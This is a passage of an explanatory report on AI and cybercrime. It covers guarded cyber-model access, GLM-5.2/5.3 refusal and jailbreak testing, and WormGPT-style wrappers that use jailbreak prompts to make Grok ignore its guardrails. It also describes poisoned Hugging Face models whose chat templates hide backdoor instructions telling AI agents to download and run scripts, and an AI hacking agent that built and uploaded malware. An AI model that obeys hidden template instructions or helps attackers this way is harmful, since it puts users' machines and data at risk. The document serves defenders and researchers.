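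The software developer Andrew O'Shei is most concerned about the volunteers who maintain open-source software. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026), he argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the independent projects those companies depend on face automated searches for flaws without the same help. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, and even organisations in Daybreak Red need separate approval to use it.

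His criticism applies less well to the programmes as a whole. Anthropic lists open-source maintainers among those eligible for Defense Access, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to widening access, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, and maintainers can apply for some of the subsidy. But maintainers still have to apply, and neither company lets an individual apply for the tier meant for developing exploits.

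Anthropic has also started building its strongest models into other companies' security products. Customers might receive a list of suggested patches, but they can't instruct the model directly. These products reach defenders who would never apply for special access. They wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much unless somebody already sold one for the exact analysis it needed.

The programmes therefore solve part of the problem Hugging Face described. They suit a company that has planned ahead, can prove who it is and is willing to send its data to the provider. A company that doesn't meet those conditions can use an open model instead if it has the hardware.

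### The model wasn't labelled uncensored

Hugging Face used the original GLM-5.2 from Z.ai's own account, not an uncensored model, so this story is not an endorsement of uncensored models. Z.ai was founded in Beijing in 2019 by researchers from Tsinghua University and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It released GLM-5.2 on June 16 as a general model for coding and long automated jobs. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article, compared it with Claude and GPT on tasks such as building websites and writing business documents.

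GLM-5.2 was an ordinary release, but its guardrails were very weak in some areas. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported that it refused none of the tasks SaferAI set it in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work that could be used for medicine or weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. SaferAI counted such refusals as a strength, but they would have hindered an investigator trying to analyze a log full of attack commands.

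SaferAI's result seems to contradict the refusals that CAISI recorded, most likely because SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, didn't state a malicious purpose. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. So GLM-5.2 has had some refusal training, but it could still score zero refusals on a test that doesn't trigger that training.

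The label "uncensored" is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves, because it describes what the maker did or intended, not how often the model refuses. Sokhansanj found that uncensored models don't always comply, and GLM-5.2, which isn't labeled uncensored, refused nothing in SaferAI's test. A buyer who avoided every page marked "uncensored" would still find GLM-5.2 and might assume it had guardrails like Claude's.

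A model from a well-known developer may also come with little documentation of its risks. Z.ai helped write the risk management framework for open-weight models by Tse and colleagues, but The Next Web reports that it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. A company that hosts such a model has to supply its own filter. Mistral released a filter called Shieldstral in the same week as SaferAI's findings. It is a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

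### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on August 14, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights before.

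The caution was a response to a large jump in ability. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws, and it also became much better at exploiting them. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 54.4 per cent on this benchmark, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. CAISI had independently measured 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, so Z.ai's figure for the older model, at least, is credible.

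A delay can give defenders a head start. Z.ai offered to use GLM models to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said the models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws. But finding a flaw in two weeks is much easier than getting every hospital and small business to install the fix. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it couldn't control how people changed or used the model. Its checks on verified users could therefore restrict only the copies it ran itself, not altered versions such as the one from the start-up Abliteration.

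OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned after the launch that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated. It cited British and American government tests in which another leading open model, Kimi K3, failed to achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. But in September, Anthropic got GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on browser flaws.

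In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also tested the new safeguards. Simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious users could do, and acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. Like CAISI's safeguard tests, this comparison favours the guarded commercial service. But a company that hosts GLM-5.3 without adding a filter faces much the same conditions as the test, so its customers wouldn't need the weights or a program like Heretic to get past the model's refusals.

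## WormGPT and its successors: models sold for crime

Unlike GLM-5.3, WormGPT was a small model, and a programmer sold it openly as a hacking tool. It went on sale in June 2023 on Hack Forums, an English-language forum with a busy market in cybercrime tools, and closed about two months later. Other sellers have used the name since.

### The original WormGPT

WormGPT's seller, who posted as "Last", promised an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". In August 2023, the journalist Brian Krebs of Krebs on Security identified him as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer from Portugal, and interviewed him. Morais said WormGPT had always run on GPT-J, EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter base model. He said anyone who tested it could see that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI" or from a jailbroken ChatGPT. The only difference he claimed was an unusually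 big dataset.

His customers were therefore paying for something close to what Hartford had already released free on Hugging Face. Krebs reported licence prices of €500 to €5,000. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) gives prices of €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and about €5,000 for a private installation.

When customers tried to use WormGPT for ransomware and phishing, Morais began adding guardrails. He told Krebs that he had blocked subjects such as murder, kidnapping, ransomware and financial crime. WormGPT's channel on the messaging app Telegram announced, "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" ("Blackhat" is slang for criminal hacking.) But on the forums, where he posted as "Last", Morais was still telling potential buyers that WormGPT would write malware most antivirus programs would miss.

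WormGPT closed on August 8, the day Krebs published his article, and its makers blamed the publicity. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes a similar complaint about the media from people who said they had developed a much-reported crime chatbot, which the paper doesn't name. That chatbot also used GPT-J, and its self-described developers admitted that it was only an unrestricted version of ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same results from the same free model.

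### Claims that rest on the sellers' word

Much of what people repeat about WormGPT comes from its advertising. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says WormGPT's creator claimed to have trained GPT-J further on confidential data about malware. That would make WormGPT more than a renamed model, but Morais gave Krebs no evidence for it. *Malla*, the 2024 study of criminal chatbot services, reports paying for WormGPT and never receiving access, so it couldn't test the claim.

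They checked WormGPT's income and found that two cryptocurrency addresses it used received 84 payments worth $28,325 between July 20 and September 12, 2023. Morais had told Krebs that roughly 200 customers had paid, which is possible if some of them paid earlier or in another way. The last payments came five weeks after the reported closure, so either somebody was still selling the service or people were paying for a product that no longer existed.

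There is less evidence about FraudGPT. Netenrich, a security company, reported in July 2023 that someone was promoting it on Telegram and criminal markets. The Hacker News (2023) repeated the seller's description of what it could do and its prices, $200 a month or $1,700 a year. Tech Newsday's *FraudGPT tool launches on dark web* (2023) repeated the seller's claim of more than 3,000 confirmed sales. Selling 3,000 one-month subscriptions would have brought in $600,000, about 21 times what the *Malla* researchers traced to WormGPT. The claim could still be true, but the *Malla* researchers paid for FraudGPT as well and received nothing.

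### How the *Malla* study tested criminal chatbots

The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, posted between November 2022 and October 2023. They filtered these with GPT-4, checked the results by hand, and found 14 chatbot services for sale. The study's often-cited total of 212 malicious services also includes 198 public chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, ordinary websites where anyone can publish a chatbot with their own instructions. They counted a chatbot as malicious if its description looked suspicious and it gave at least one usable answer when they asked it three times for something harmful.

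The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. Three more sellers (of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT) took payment and sent nothing. Ten purchases are too few to estimate how common such scams are.

To find out which models the services ran on, the researchers read the source code where they had it and otherwise monitored network traffic. For three services they also trained a classifier to recognise six candidate models from their answers. Across the services and the public chatbots they identified eight models, all made by other developers, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and an uncensored version of Llama 2. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired two of its older models in January 2024, because their sellers had no models of their own.

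The services weren't very good. Between 5 and 67 per cent of their answers to requests for malicious code contained a program that compiled, depending on the service, and a higher price didn't mean better results. BadGPT cost $120 a month and scored 22 per cent, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and scored 57. The researchers also requested attacks on two publicly known flaws. Of the resulting programs, 22 compiled, but none worked.

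The chatbots did no better at phishing. In one test, 83 people recognised 78 per cent of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69 per cent of older ones written by people. The test hid sender addresses and links, which often reveal that a real email is phishing. These results date from 2023 and are weak evidence of what a product built on a current model can write, but they give reason to doubt the alarm of that year. The security company SlashNext, for example, had called a WormGPT email "remarkably persuasive" after its own test.

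### What researchers found inside later products

The WormGPT name remained in use after the original product was gone. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes a review of criminal forums that included fifty threads about AI products marketed for crime. WormGPT accounted for 26 per cent of the product mentions and FraudGPT for 18 per cent. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) calls WormGPT a generic trademark for unrestricted AI and says the modern versions share no code with the original.

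| Product | First advertised or seen | What the seller claimed | What researchers found inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| "WormGPT" from xzin0vich | October 2024 | An AI for cybersecurity and hacking | Mixtral with new instructions, possibly trained further |
| Xanthorox | October 2024 | Its own models on its own servers | Gemini and other commercial products |
| "WormGPT" from keanu | February 2025 | An "Uncensored Assistant" | Grok with new instructions |
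| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | A custom-built model | Not established |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | Nothing about the model | Not established |

Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks gained access to chatbots sold by keanu and xzin0vich on the criminal site BreachForums. He used jailbreaks to make each chatbot reveal its system prompt. Keanu's chatbot was a wrapper, a program that passes the customer's messages to someone else's model. It sent them to xAI's Grok, with instructions to ignore Grok's guardrails. The system prompt of xzin0vich's chatbot mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the chatbot gave technical details that fit Mixtral's design.

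A chatbot's statements about itself are weak evidence, because models get such facts wrong and a seller can plant false ones. Simonovich considered the possibility of planted statements. It seems unlikely in keanu's case, because after the instructions leaked, a new version appeared that was designed to keep them secret, and a seller would have had no reason to hide a decoy.

The developer of Xanthorox, a chatbot sold for crime, charged $300 a month and claimed that he had built its models himself and ran them without an outside provider. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for the security company Trend Micro and reported in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* that its instructions contained a jailbreak. A developer who controls his own model doesn't need one. The chatbot also identified itself as Google's Gemini, and Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models. The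 February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* added that Xanthorox used several companies' AI products and that Google had disabled the accounts it identified.

Unit 42 examined the last two products in the table, WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT, in November 2025 and concluded instead that they were "purpose-built" for attacks. WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, and its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. In Unit 42's tests, it wrote a working program for encrypting a victim's files, along with a ransom note. KawaiiGPT was free and wrote simpler programs for moving through a network and stealing email.

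These tests are good evidence of what the products will write, but not of how their developers made them. A jailbroken commercial model or a free uncensored one could produce the same output. WormGPT 4's developers refuse to say whether they trained a model or use jailbreaks. They offer buyers the source code, but that may be only the code of a wrapper. KawaiiGPT's developer says it is custom-built, which Unit 42 reports without endorsing. One of his updates to users mentions work involving Grok and Claude, which makes the claim harder to believe. Rapid7 sees little evidence that KawaiiGPT does anything technically sophisticated.

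### Ordinary models with a criminal sales pitch

In every case where researchers have identified the model inside one of these products, another developer had made it. Mattia Vincenzi extracted the instructions from bots with names such as WolfGPT, FraudGPT and DarkGPT and found that most were existing models under new brands, according to Red Hot Cyber. Such a product is criminal mainly because of its instructions, its advertising and what customers do with it. The Grok model that answered keanu's customers also answered xAI's ordinary users, and inspecting its weights would have revealed nothing wrong.

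The reason sellers adapt existing models instead of training their own is probably economic. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found that most criminals would rather misuse existing models than build their own, because it is cheaper, faster and more reliable. Training a competitive model takes money and expertise that few sellers have, and a customer on Telegram can't easily tell whether the seller trained one.

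Products trained on criminal data would be an exception, since training changes the weights. A model trained to write better malware would still differ from an ordinary one after a new owner removed the sales pitch. Simonovich thought xzin0vich had "likely" trained Mixtral further on illicit material, but his evidence, the instructions and technical details, identifies the base model and doesn't show any extra training. When Sancho and colleagues questioned Xanthorox about its training, its answers pointed only to a flirtatious personality and the removal of guardrails. They also showed no knowledge of fairly recent security flaws, which is surprising for a model supposedly trained for hacking.

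Self-hosted products are another possible exception. *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops* reports that the security company Group-IB found several vendors renting out models they ran themselves, from $30 a month, with more than 1,000 users combined. These products aren't wrappers around a commercial service, but they may still be ordinary models, because a seller can download an uncensored model and host it without training anything.

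Even proof that someone had trained a model on malware wouldn't show that it was built for crime. An antivirus company might also train a model on malware, and that model could be just as useful to a criminal who obtained it. The argument that packaging and use make a model malicious fits the known wrappers very well, but it may not hold for products nobody has examined.

A criminal service is easier to stop when the seller rents a model than when he runs one himself. In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Simonovich says that xAI could look for the criminal instructions and cut off the accounts that use them, although new accounts would appear. Mistral can't do that to someone who runs Mixtral on his own server.

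### How much these products help criminals

Hughes and colleagues gathered 97,895 threads related to AI from cybercrime forums, started between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. People showed plenty of curiosity about what the researchers call "Dark AI", but most of the discussion was speculation and requests for free access. Users complained that the products didn't write usable code without expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using them successfully to learn or to build tools, and interest had been falling since early 2024.

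Buyers' reviews were often harsh too. One reviewer, quoted in ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?*, called WormGPT "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT" and said it was just as restrictive. Others accused its developer of running a scam. Rapid7 describes many of the smaller brands as "scam-of-the-month" services, but says some do provide unrestricted answers.

This seems to contradict Unit 42, which argues that such products let almost anyone attempt attacks that once took expertise. Both could be partly right, because Unit 42 tested what the products can write and Hughes and colleagues studied whether criminals benefit. A beginner who wants ransomware can already get ready-made programs on the same forums, so a chatbot that writes a basic one may add little. However, forum posts can miss successes, because a criminal who has found a profitable method has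 good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, but think sellers would have advertised any real successes.

AI in general helps criminals more than WormGPT and its successors do. Hughes and colleagues found that AI was already changing fraud, social media bots and romance scams, mostly through mainstream models. Rapid7 says that criminals at the cheap end of the market often use free tools or stolen accounts on legitimate services instead of subscribing to a criminal product. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which Google believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. This is much harder than writing a phishing email, and evidence from 2023 or 2024 would not have predicted it, but the case doesn't show what products sold as WormGPT can do.

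In the forum research, users complained after late 2024 that jailbreaks for commercial models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Many turned to open models they could run offline, but found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails make large-scale misuse harder for beginners. Open models have improved since those complaints, and GLM-5.3 in particular has reduced their disadvantage.

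### Whether a company could buy one by mistake

Someone who joins a hacking forum and pays a pseudonymous seller in cryptocurrency for a chatbot called WormGPT knows roughly what they are buying. A company looking for help with its invoices is very unlikely to do this by accident.

ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) reports that some of the most active malicious AI tools are sold outside the forums, on ordinary websites with pricing pages and checkouts, which anyone can find through Google. Xanthorox had a public website, documentation on GitHub and instructional videos on YouTube. Its developer said it was for ethical hacking and security research, and he threatened in his terms to close the account of anyone who made phishing sites. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that Xzin0vich used similar language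 in his advertisement, where he mentioned finding vulnerabilities and taking defensive measures, and disclaimed responsibility for what users did.

Security staff are the most likely to fall for this, since they may be looking for a model that won't block their work as guarded models blocked Hugging Face's. An employee in a hurry could mistake Xanthorox for a specialist product and expense the $300 monthly fee, if the company could pay in cryptocurrency. Being required to pay that way ought to prompt the finance department to ask questions.

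KawaiiGPT was free on GitHub, and Unit 42 often had it running in under five minutes. Its web page described it as a tool for "pentesting", or authorised test attacks, but also called it "sadistic" and advertised "cyber offense". Anyone who read the page carefully had some warning, but a programmer following a link from a list of security tools might not read it.

A company that made this mistake would have problems even if the chatbot answered every question well. Xanthorox promised privacy on its own servers but sent customers' questions to Google and other providers. A security tester who pasted in details of a client's network would have disclosed them to an unaccountable seller and to companies the client had never agreed to. The service could also disappear without warning if a provider closed the seller's accounts. Google describes a black market in stolen API keys, the codes that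 let a program use a commercial model and charge the owner's account. A wrapper's customer cannot know whose account is being charged for the answers. With KawaiiGPT, the company's own computer would also be running a program from someone who seeks out criminals as users.

Buyers can't reliably identify a malicious model by the wording of its advertisement. After Morais stopped presenting WormGPT as a tool for crime, he sold it as "Best GPT Alternative Without Limits — Privacy Focused", a description that would almost fit Venice. Venice, however, has a named founder, and Dolphin's makers published a model card that identifies the underlying Mistral model. Xanthorox's customers were given a false account of the product they were using, while WormGPT 4's customers were told nothing about what it was built on.

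## The infected "uncensored" models of November 2026

In November 2026, attackers lured people into downloading malware by promising unrestricted models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, by the security researcher Düzgün (2026), describes a November 26 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face (a repository is the collection of files behind a model's page). Five repositories held models that someone had rigged to harm whoever ran them. Two accounts had uploaded all five and advertised them as uncensored or abliterated. By November 27, the five had a total of 2,428 downloads.

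### How the two attacks worked

An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models, on November 22 and 24. Each file had a complete Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running models never reads. The program was a remote access trojan, which lets someone else control the computer. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) says it could, among other things, read passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

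The user had to start the trojan. On November 26, Mir2k changed a set of instructions packaged with both models so that they directed the models to begin every answer with a command that would start the trojan if the user ran it. Loading a model didn't start the trojan, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out, and neither did chatting with the model, as long as the user ignored the command.

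Because of the delay, anyone who tried the models in their first few days would have found that they behaved like ordinary chatbots. Those early copies contain the trojan too, but not the instructions that would get a user to run it.

The other account, timdedid, uploaded three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with "cyber" in their names. They targeted AI agents, programs that let a model carry out tasks on a computer. When the user's message contained a very common phrase, hidden instructions told the agent to download a script and run it. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

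### The chat template

Both accounts hid their instructions in the chat template, a small program that comes with nearly every chat model. A model processes a conversation as one long piece of text and has no built-in way to distinguish speakers. Before each reply, the template labels which parts came from the user, the model and the operator, and joins them into that text.

A template can also add its own text, and can be set to do so only under certain conditions. Legitimate uses include turning on a reasoning mode and telling the model which tools it may use. But an attacker can use the same feature to insert instructions that never appear in the chat window. The model cannot distinguish these from the operator's instructions, so it tends to follow them.

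*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) had measured how well this works before Düzgün found it in real attacks. The researchers tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families. When a message contained the trigger phrase, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 per cent on average. With other templates, the models inserted web addresses chosen by the attacker in more than 80 per cent of triggered cases. The researchers found no measurable difference from the original models when the trigger was absent.

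A company's usual defences may not help. A filter that checks what users type won't find anything wrong, because the template adds the malicious text separately. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Fogel and colleagues explain that the attack relies on a model's ability to follow instructions, which developers work hard to improve.

They call this kind of attack a backdoor. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so replacing the template removes the problem. Düzgün released a free tool that rebuilds a clean file around the original weights. Harmful behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the weights has no such simple repair.

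Templates can protect users too. Pillar Security, where Fogel works, tested a template that clearly separates users' text from trusted instructions. The template and a safety-focused system prompt together improved seven models' refusal of jailbreaks by an average of 12.5 per cent, with no loss on harmless requests.

### What each file format allows

How much an attacker can hide in a model file, and whether it can run by itself, depends partly on the format.

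| Format | What it stores | What can happen on opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Weights, plus instructions for rebuilding the model | The instructions can run any code on the computer |
| Safetensors | Weights and a description of their layout | The file itself runs no code |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and usually the chat template | The file normally runs no code, but its template can steer the model |

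Pickle is the oldest of the three and comes from the programming language Python. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* calls it the default format for the weights of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, and warns that opening a pickle file can run an attacker's code. Developers created safetensors to avoid this. A pickle file is not suspicious in itself, though, because well-known companies still publish them. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3 per cent of them, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

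Recent versions of PyTorch reduce the danger by running only instructions on an approved list, unless the user overrides the restriction. This also blocks some harmless models. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which a similar tool, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

GGUF is the format that a company running a compressed model on its own computers is most likely to use. Fogel and colleagues estimate that it accounts for about 89.5 per cent of the compressed models on Hugging Face. Original developers usually publish full-size weights, and redistributors do much of the conversion to GGUF, during which they can change the template.

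Opening a GGUF file is much safer than opening an untrusted pickle file. JFrog, a software security company, knows of only one public case in which loading a GGUF model could run malicious code. The flaw was in old versions of one library, and its developers have fixed it. The five models in Düzgün's scan relied on a person or an agent to run the command, so they didn't need such a flaw.

The safetensors format would have stopped part of Mir2k's attack. Its loading software rejects a file with anything left over after the weights, so there would have been nowhere to attach the trojan. But the format protects only the weights file, and buyers download the whole repository. That includes the chat template, which is stored in a separate file and which an attacker can alter just as easily.

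### Fake models that were really programs

Other attackers that autumn didn't provide a working model. Some repositories include Python scripts, which unusual models may need in order to run. Software for loading models normally doesn't run these scripts unless the user turns on a setting called "trust remote code". If the user does, the publisher's scripts can do almost anything the user could do on that computer.

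In October, the security company Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories that used this setting, from seven accounts (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2 to attract people who run servers with powerful graphics chips. The most popular one contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner on the server, disguised it as part of the operating system and restarted it if someone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

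Hugging Face removed the accounts behind the first wave after Pluto reported them, and 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote about the case on October 31, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake model, but a copy from another account was still available.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case JFrog found on November 24. A new account had published a program that steals passwords and access keys from servers, disguised as a version of Meta's Llama 3.2. JFrog concluded that ARTEX, an AI hacking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had written, uploaded and tested the program. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's keys and database password to Hugging Face. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

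Five hours later the same account published another fake, named after a Mistral model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of any victims. The attack suggests that fake models will become easier to produce, since an agent can make another as soon as a platform removes the last one.

Leaving the "trust remote code" setting off would have blocked the main route in both campaigns, but it isn't a complete defence. In June 2026, Pluto disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, that let a malicious model run code even with the setting off. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) notes that organisations following Hugging Face's security advice were exposed too.

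### Why the automatic scans missed them

According to a July copy of Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository. It also checks pickle files separately and displays results from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI. None of these checks flagged Mir2k's trojan. Faisal reports that Düzgün ran antivirus engines and pickle scanners on the live files and found nothing.

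Hugging Face's malware scanner may have missed Mir2k's first model partly because of its size. By late November, according to KIberblick, Hugging Face's documentation said the scanner covered only files under 2 gigabytes. The model had 9 billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits each, so the scanner probably never examined it.

The timdedid models had only 1.7 billion parameters and may have been under the limit, but they contained no malware to find. The harmful part was a short piece of English in the template, which a scanner that looks for known malicious programs is not designed to flag. Fogel and colleagues had already uploaded poisoned templates to Hugging Face as a test, and the templates passed every automated scan on the site.

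Pluto's fake Qwen2 models got through for a similar reason. Antipov explains that the scanners from JFrog and Protect AI checked for known malware and risky file formats but did not recognise what the Python scripts would do. The agent's second fake model had no weights, so there was no pickle file to check, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Even malicious pickle files can get past the scanners. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the security company uploaded one to a test repository and no scanner detected it.

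A buyer can also mistake an unfinished scan for a clean one. Hugging Face says that a file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake model from March that was downloaded 108 times in three days. When the people who found it checked, every scanner had either reported no issue or not yet finished.

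Reading the template would have exposed the hidden instructions in all five of Düzgün's cases, at least after November 26. Pillar Security says the practical obstacle is that people don't yet treat templates as potentially dangerous code. But checking the template on the model's page isn't always enough. In an earlier warning, Pillar Security reported that an attacker could make the page display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one.

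### What download counts measure

Many users assume that a model with many downloads is safe because somebody would have noticed a problem. Pluto's main fake had 28,412 downloads by October 28, even though it couldn't answer any questions.

The download count measures file requests, so it doesn't show how many people tried a model or were satisfied with it. One automated system can download the same model many times, and attackers can inflate the number. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that in May 2026, a copycat of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that installed password-stealing malware became one of the top trending repositories on Hugging Face, with more than 200,000 downloads. Claw Times adds that most of the 667 accounts that had liked it appeared to be automatically generated, and that the downloads may have been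 fake too.

For the same reason, download counts are a poor measure of the damage. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the report's title but acknowledges in the text that downloads aren't people. KIberblick notes that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Downloads reached 2,807 before Hugging Face disabled the models, and some of the later ones may have come from researchers who had read the report. A copy of timdedid's model on Ollama had another 173 downloads on November 29, when KIberblick confirmed that its digital fingerprint matched the malicious original.

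The campaign Pluto studied suggests that few downloads may lead to a lasting infection. Its repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, and Pluto estimated that the attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. Pluto also watched nine machines, apparently from one company's cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

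### Why most alarms would be false

Better scanners would help, but infected models are so rare that even a very accurate scanner would flag more clean models than infected ones. This base-rate problem affects any test for something rare.

Suppose a scanner checks N repositories, of which B are malicious. It catches a fraction s of the malicious ones and wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are real is:

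real share = s × B / (s × B + f × (N − B))

According to Faisal, Hugging Face had 226,310 GGUF repositories at the time of Düzgün's scan. Suppose the five Düzgün found were the only malicious ones, and a scanner catches all five but wrongly flags one harmless repository in a thousand. It would raise 5 real alarms and about 226 false ones, so about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

An error rate of one in a thousand would be very good by current standards. Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan, a scanner Hugging Face uses for pickle files, on 706 harmless files, and it wrongly flagged 177 (25.1 per cent). They also checked 21 popular files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and judged them all harmless. Users who keep seeing warnings like these will probably learn to ignore them. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false positives, because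 code inside a model file isn't always malicious.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, is much more accurate. It follows what a pickle file would do with each piece of code it loads, instead of flagging certain names wherever they appear. On a test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the rest, so about 93 per cent of its alarms were real. That share was so high partly because almost 9 per cent of the test files were malicious. A GGUF scanner with the same error rates would raise nearly 1,600 false alarms on Hugging Face and five real ones, so only 0.3 per cent of its alarms would be real.

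This is mainly a problem for Hugging Face, which can't delete hundreds of innocent people's models based only on an automatic flag, so somebody has to look at each one. It matters less to a company choosing a single model. An alarm from the one-in-a-thousand scanner raises the chance that a GGUF repository is malicious from about 1 in 45,000 to about 1 in 46. The model is still probably harmless, but if there are dozens of similar ones, the company loses little by picking another.

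Scanning each distinct template only once would also reduce the work, because most GGUF models reuse a template that many others have. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026. If a scanner wrongly flagged one template in a thousand, a person would have about three false alarms to read instead of 226. An attacker who changes even one line creates a new template, which would stand out because almost no other model uses it. This method works only for templates, however, and would not have found the trojan that Mir2k attached to the end of the file.

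### Why the true number is probably higher than five

Düzgün's count of five includes only the models that one method found on one day. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates and looked for hidden data in GGUF files. It could not count repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, such as those in the JFrog case. It would also have missed a model with harmful behaviour trained into its weights, because the model's template could be normal.

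Researchers using other methods have found other cases. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (November 2026), which detects malicious models by watching what they do when they run, reports four samples of real malware. *Canary*, an undated audit of 185,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face, claims to have found 24 malicious templates with, by the auditor's own assessment, no false positives. That is nearly five times as many as Düzgün found, in a smaller set of models. The two audits may define "malicious" differently, because *Canary* also looks for templates that suppress content.

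Most of the one-in-a-thousand scanner's alarms would still be false if there were 24 or even 50 malicious repositories instead of five. About 10 per cent of the alarms would be real with 24, and about 18 per cent with 50.

### What "uncensored" tells a buyer

Düzgün flagged five malicious models, all of which used "uncensored" or "abliterated" as bait, but they are a tiny share of the models with those labels. Hugging Face had more than 6,500 such models in July, by Stokel-Walker's count, and the number has probably grown since then. Five is less than 0.1 per cent of that total. A company that treated the words as a warning of malware would therefore reject thousands of models that were not flagged, though some of those could also be unsafe.

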